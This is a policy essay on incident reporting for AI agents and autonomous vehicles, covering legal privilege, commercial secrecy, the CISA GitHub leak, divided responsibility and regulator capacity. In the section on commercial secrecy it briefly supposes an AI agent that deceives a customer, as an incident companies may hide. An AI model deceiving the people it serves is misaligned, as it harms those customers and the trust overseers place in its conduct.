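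Courts have disagreed about where facts end and analysis begins. Kentucky's highest court ruled in 2014 that a hospital couldn't use the federal law to withhold information that the state requires it to report. Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right in 2004 to see records of adverse medical incidents, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the federal law didn't override that right. Hospitals that can't predict such rulings have less reason to be frank, which weakens the law's main benefit.

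A similar law for AI would be harder to make fair. A lawyer can show a patient's record to another doctor, who can usually work out what went wrong. When an AI agent fails, the facts may consist of a log of several million tokens and a model that the company has since switched off. If the company's analysis is secret, those facts alone may be of little use to the person who was harmed. A fair law would require the company to preserve the exact model and its tools, and to let a court-appointed expert run them.

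### Commercial secrecy

Companies also withhold reports because these may embarrass them or help competitors. They can even withhold information from their own staff. Macrae describes reports that Uber discouraged some employees from looking for data on its safety performance, and Miller had asked the company to give more staff access to its incident database.

Companies share incident reports more readily when the incidents don't make them look bad. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database. An airline loses little by reporting such a collision, but an AI company that reports that its agent deceived a customer may lose that customer.

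A trusted body can remove companies' names before sharing reports, but this gives little protection when there are few companies. A report about a robotaxi without a steering wheel would identify Zoox, and removing that detail might make the report useless to an engineer. The alternative is to require every company to report the same events, so that none looks worse for being honest. Companies object that outsiders will misread the figures, which is a reasonable concern when nobody publishes how much each company's systems are used. They also worry that safety discussions between rivals might count as collusion under competition law, which a government could settle by stating what they may share.

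### Channels that nobody can find

In 2026 GitGuardian, a company that scans public computer code for passwords, found that a contractor had exposed the keys to systems at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The contractor had copied the agency's files to a public folder called "Private-CISA" in a personal account on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The folder had been there since November 2025.

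GitGuardian's *How We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in 26 Hours* explains that its notification programme emailed nine automated alerts to the contractor who had written the files. The contractor, who had made the mistake, was the only person to receive them, so CISA may never have seen them. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), however, attributes to Guillaume Valadon, a GitGuardian researcher, the statement that CISA had ignored the alerts. The files also included instructions for switching off GitHub's own check for exposed passwords.

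Valadon's team found the leak on Thursday 14 May. They reported it through a portal for software vulnerabilities and tried personal contacts, but by the next morning they had received only an automatic acknowledgement. That day they asked the journalist Brian Krebs to pass on the warning, and also reached CISA directly. The files were offline about 26 hours after the first report, but CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the exposed keys. CISA says, based on its logs, that nobody used the keys outside its own systems.

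CISA later admitted that its channels "were not well defined". The portal was meant for flaws that affect other organisations, and the agency had no plan for handling a leak on GitHub. In July, CISA and four allied agencies published advice for software suppliers. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the recommendations include publishing contact details in a standard file on the website, keeping security reports separate from customer support, and promising not to prosecute researchers who act in good faith. GitGuardian adds that an organisation should publish instructions in several places and keep reports about its own systems out of the queue for product bugs.

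This advice suits security researchers, but a bus driver or a paramedic doesn't know where to look for the file. Even trained staff may not know how to use a reporting system they have heard of. When Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed hospitals in South Australia in 2006, 98% of doctors and nurses knew that their hospital had an incident reporting system, but only 43% of the doctors knew how to get the form. A public phone number on every robot would help bystanders, but it would also bring in many complaints about late deliveries, so the company would have to pay people to sort the calls.

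### When several companies share one system

Even when reporting is easy, a report may go to the wrong company. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Macrae notes that Volvo's braking would probably have prevented Herzberg's death if it had been active. A report about the car's braking could have concerned Uber or Volvo, depending on which system was on.

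With AI agents, responsibility is divided further, among the model's maker, the integrator that connects the model to tools, and the operator. Wei and Heim expect more services to combine models from several designers, so a customer may not know whose model produced a given answer. Each company can plausibly think a fault is someone else's responsibility.

A single public contact point could spare reporters from working out who needs their report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the agencies that need it. But if a contact point for autonomous systems sent one report to three companies, each might wait for the others to act. To avoid this, it could make the company that dealt with the customer responsible for getting an answer from the others by a fixed date. Small integrators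 would object that they can't compel a large model maker to reply, and they'd be right unless the law also required the model maker to respond.

### Who should run a system, and what it should require

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems combine learning with accountability. Regulators generally run the compulsory systems because they can investigate and penalise companies. Bodies without that power are better suited to running voluntary systems because people who submit reports trust them more. A regulator may also have a reason not to invite reports if many reports would make its work look bad.

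Compulsory reporting can improve behaviour as well as supply information. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But a rule that requires reports only after harm occurs excludes most of the useful warnings. Before Herzberg's death, nearly any such rule would have excluded Uber's reported near misses, which numbered up to 75 a day.

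Lowering the reporting threshold for all incidents could give the regulator more reports than it can handle. Wei and Heim therefore suggest adding voluntary channels for near misses and letting companies send a short first report of a severe incident, with the details later. They doubt that aviation's voluntary model will transfer easily to AI, because AI companies compete intensely and their staff have almost no unions to help run the programmes. A voluntary channel would also have depended on Uber's staff being willing to use it. For a test fleet, a regulator could make the permit depend on the company reviewing every near miss within, say, two days. A company that fell behind would have to drive less, as Miller proposed. But it could keep up by classifying fewer events as near misses, so someone would have to check a sample of recordings.

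Separate systems for learning and accountability make it harder to know where to report. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlapped. A single place to submit reports would help, with learning and accountability still handled separately, but people would need to know before they write a report whether the regulator will see their names.

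Wei and Heim didn't weigh the drawbacks of reporting against its benefits. The nine fields they examined show how existing systems divide the work. This is useful guidance, but it doesn't prove that the same division would be best for AI.

### Regulators without enough staff or skills

A regulator can receive a report that points to a defect and fail to see its significance. In 2007 a state trooper in Wisconsin investigated a fatal crash in a GM car and suggested that the ignition switch might explain why the airbags hadn't opened. NHTSA staff reviewed his report but didn't make the connection, and the recall came seven years later.

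In 2015 the transport department's inspector general found that one person at NHTSA did the first screening of consumers' complaints, which averaged about 330 a day. Spending a full eight-hour day on them would have allowed under 90 seconds for each. Some of the staff who interpreted statistical tests had no training in statistics. NHTSA has since gained staff with expertise in automation, but in early 2025 the government dismissed about 30 of the agency's roughly 800 employees, and press reports said that many of them worked on automated vehicles.

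States may have even less capacity. The NTSB listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department among the factors in the Tempe crash.

Regulators could charge companies a fee for each vehicle or large model and use the money to hire engineers. Companies would object to the cost, and critics would object to a regulator that depends on the industry's money. A fee set by law reduces that dependence, because a company can't withhold it after an unwelcome decision. Hiring from industry brings in skills quickly, but the people hired may want to go back to industry later.

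McGregor suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they already know how to collect reports of them and companies resist less. He hopes that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, will define the terms and open a path to wider federal reporting. This is politically realistic, but it postpones the cases that affected outsiders care about most, such as a robot with no security flaw that blocks an ambulance.

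### Reporters who never hear back

In the South Australian survey, lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting, cited by about 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses. People who hear nothing back have little reason to report again, and they can't correct a misunderstanding of their report.

A company may not reply to a report because a lawyer fears that "we have fixed the problem" will sound like an admission of fault, or because an engineer won't know the answer for weeks. The company could still say, without admitting fault, that it has received the report, who is dealing with it and when it will write again.

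CISA and its allies advise suppliers to acknowledge a researcher's report within two or three business days. A report made on a Thursday might therefore go unacknowledged until the following Tuesday, which is too late if keys have been exposed. The deadline should depend on how quickly harm could occur. The reply should also come from someone who has read the report, since GitGuardian received an automatic acknowledgement by Friday morning and still had to find a journalist.
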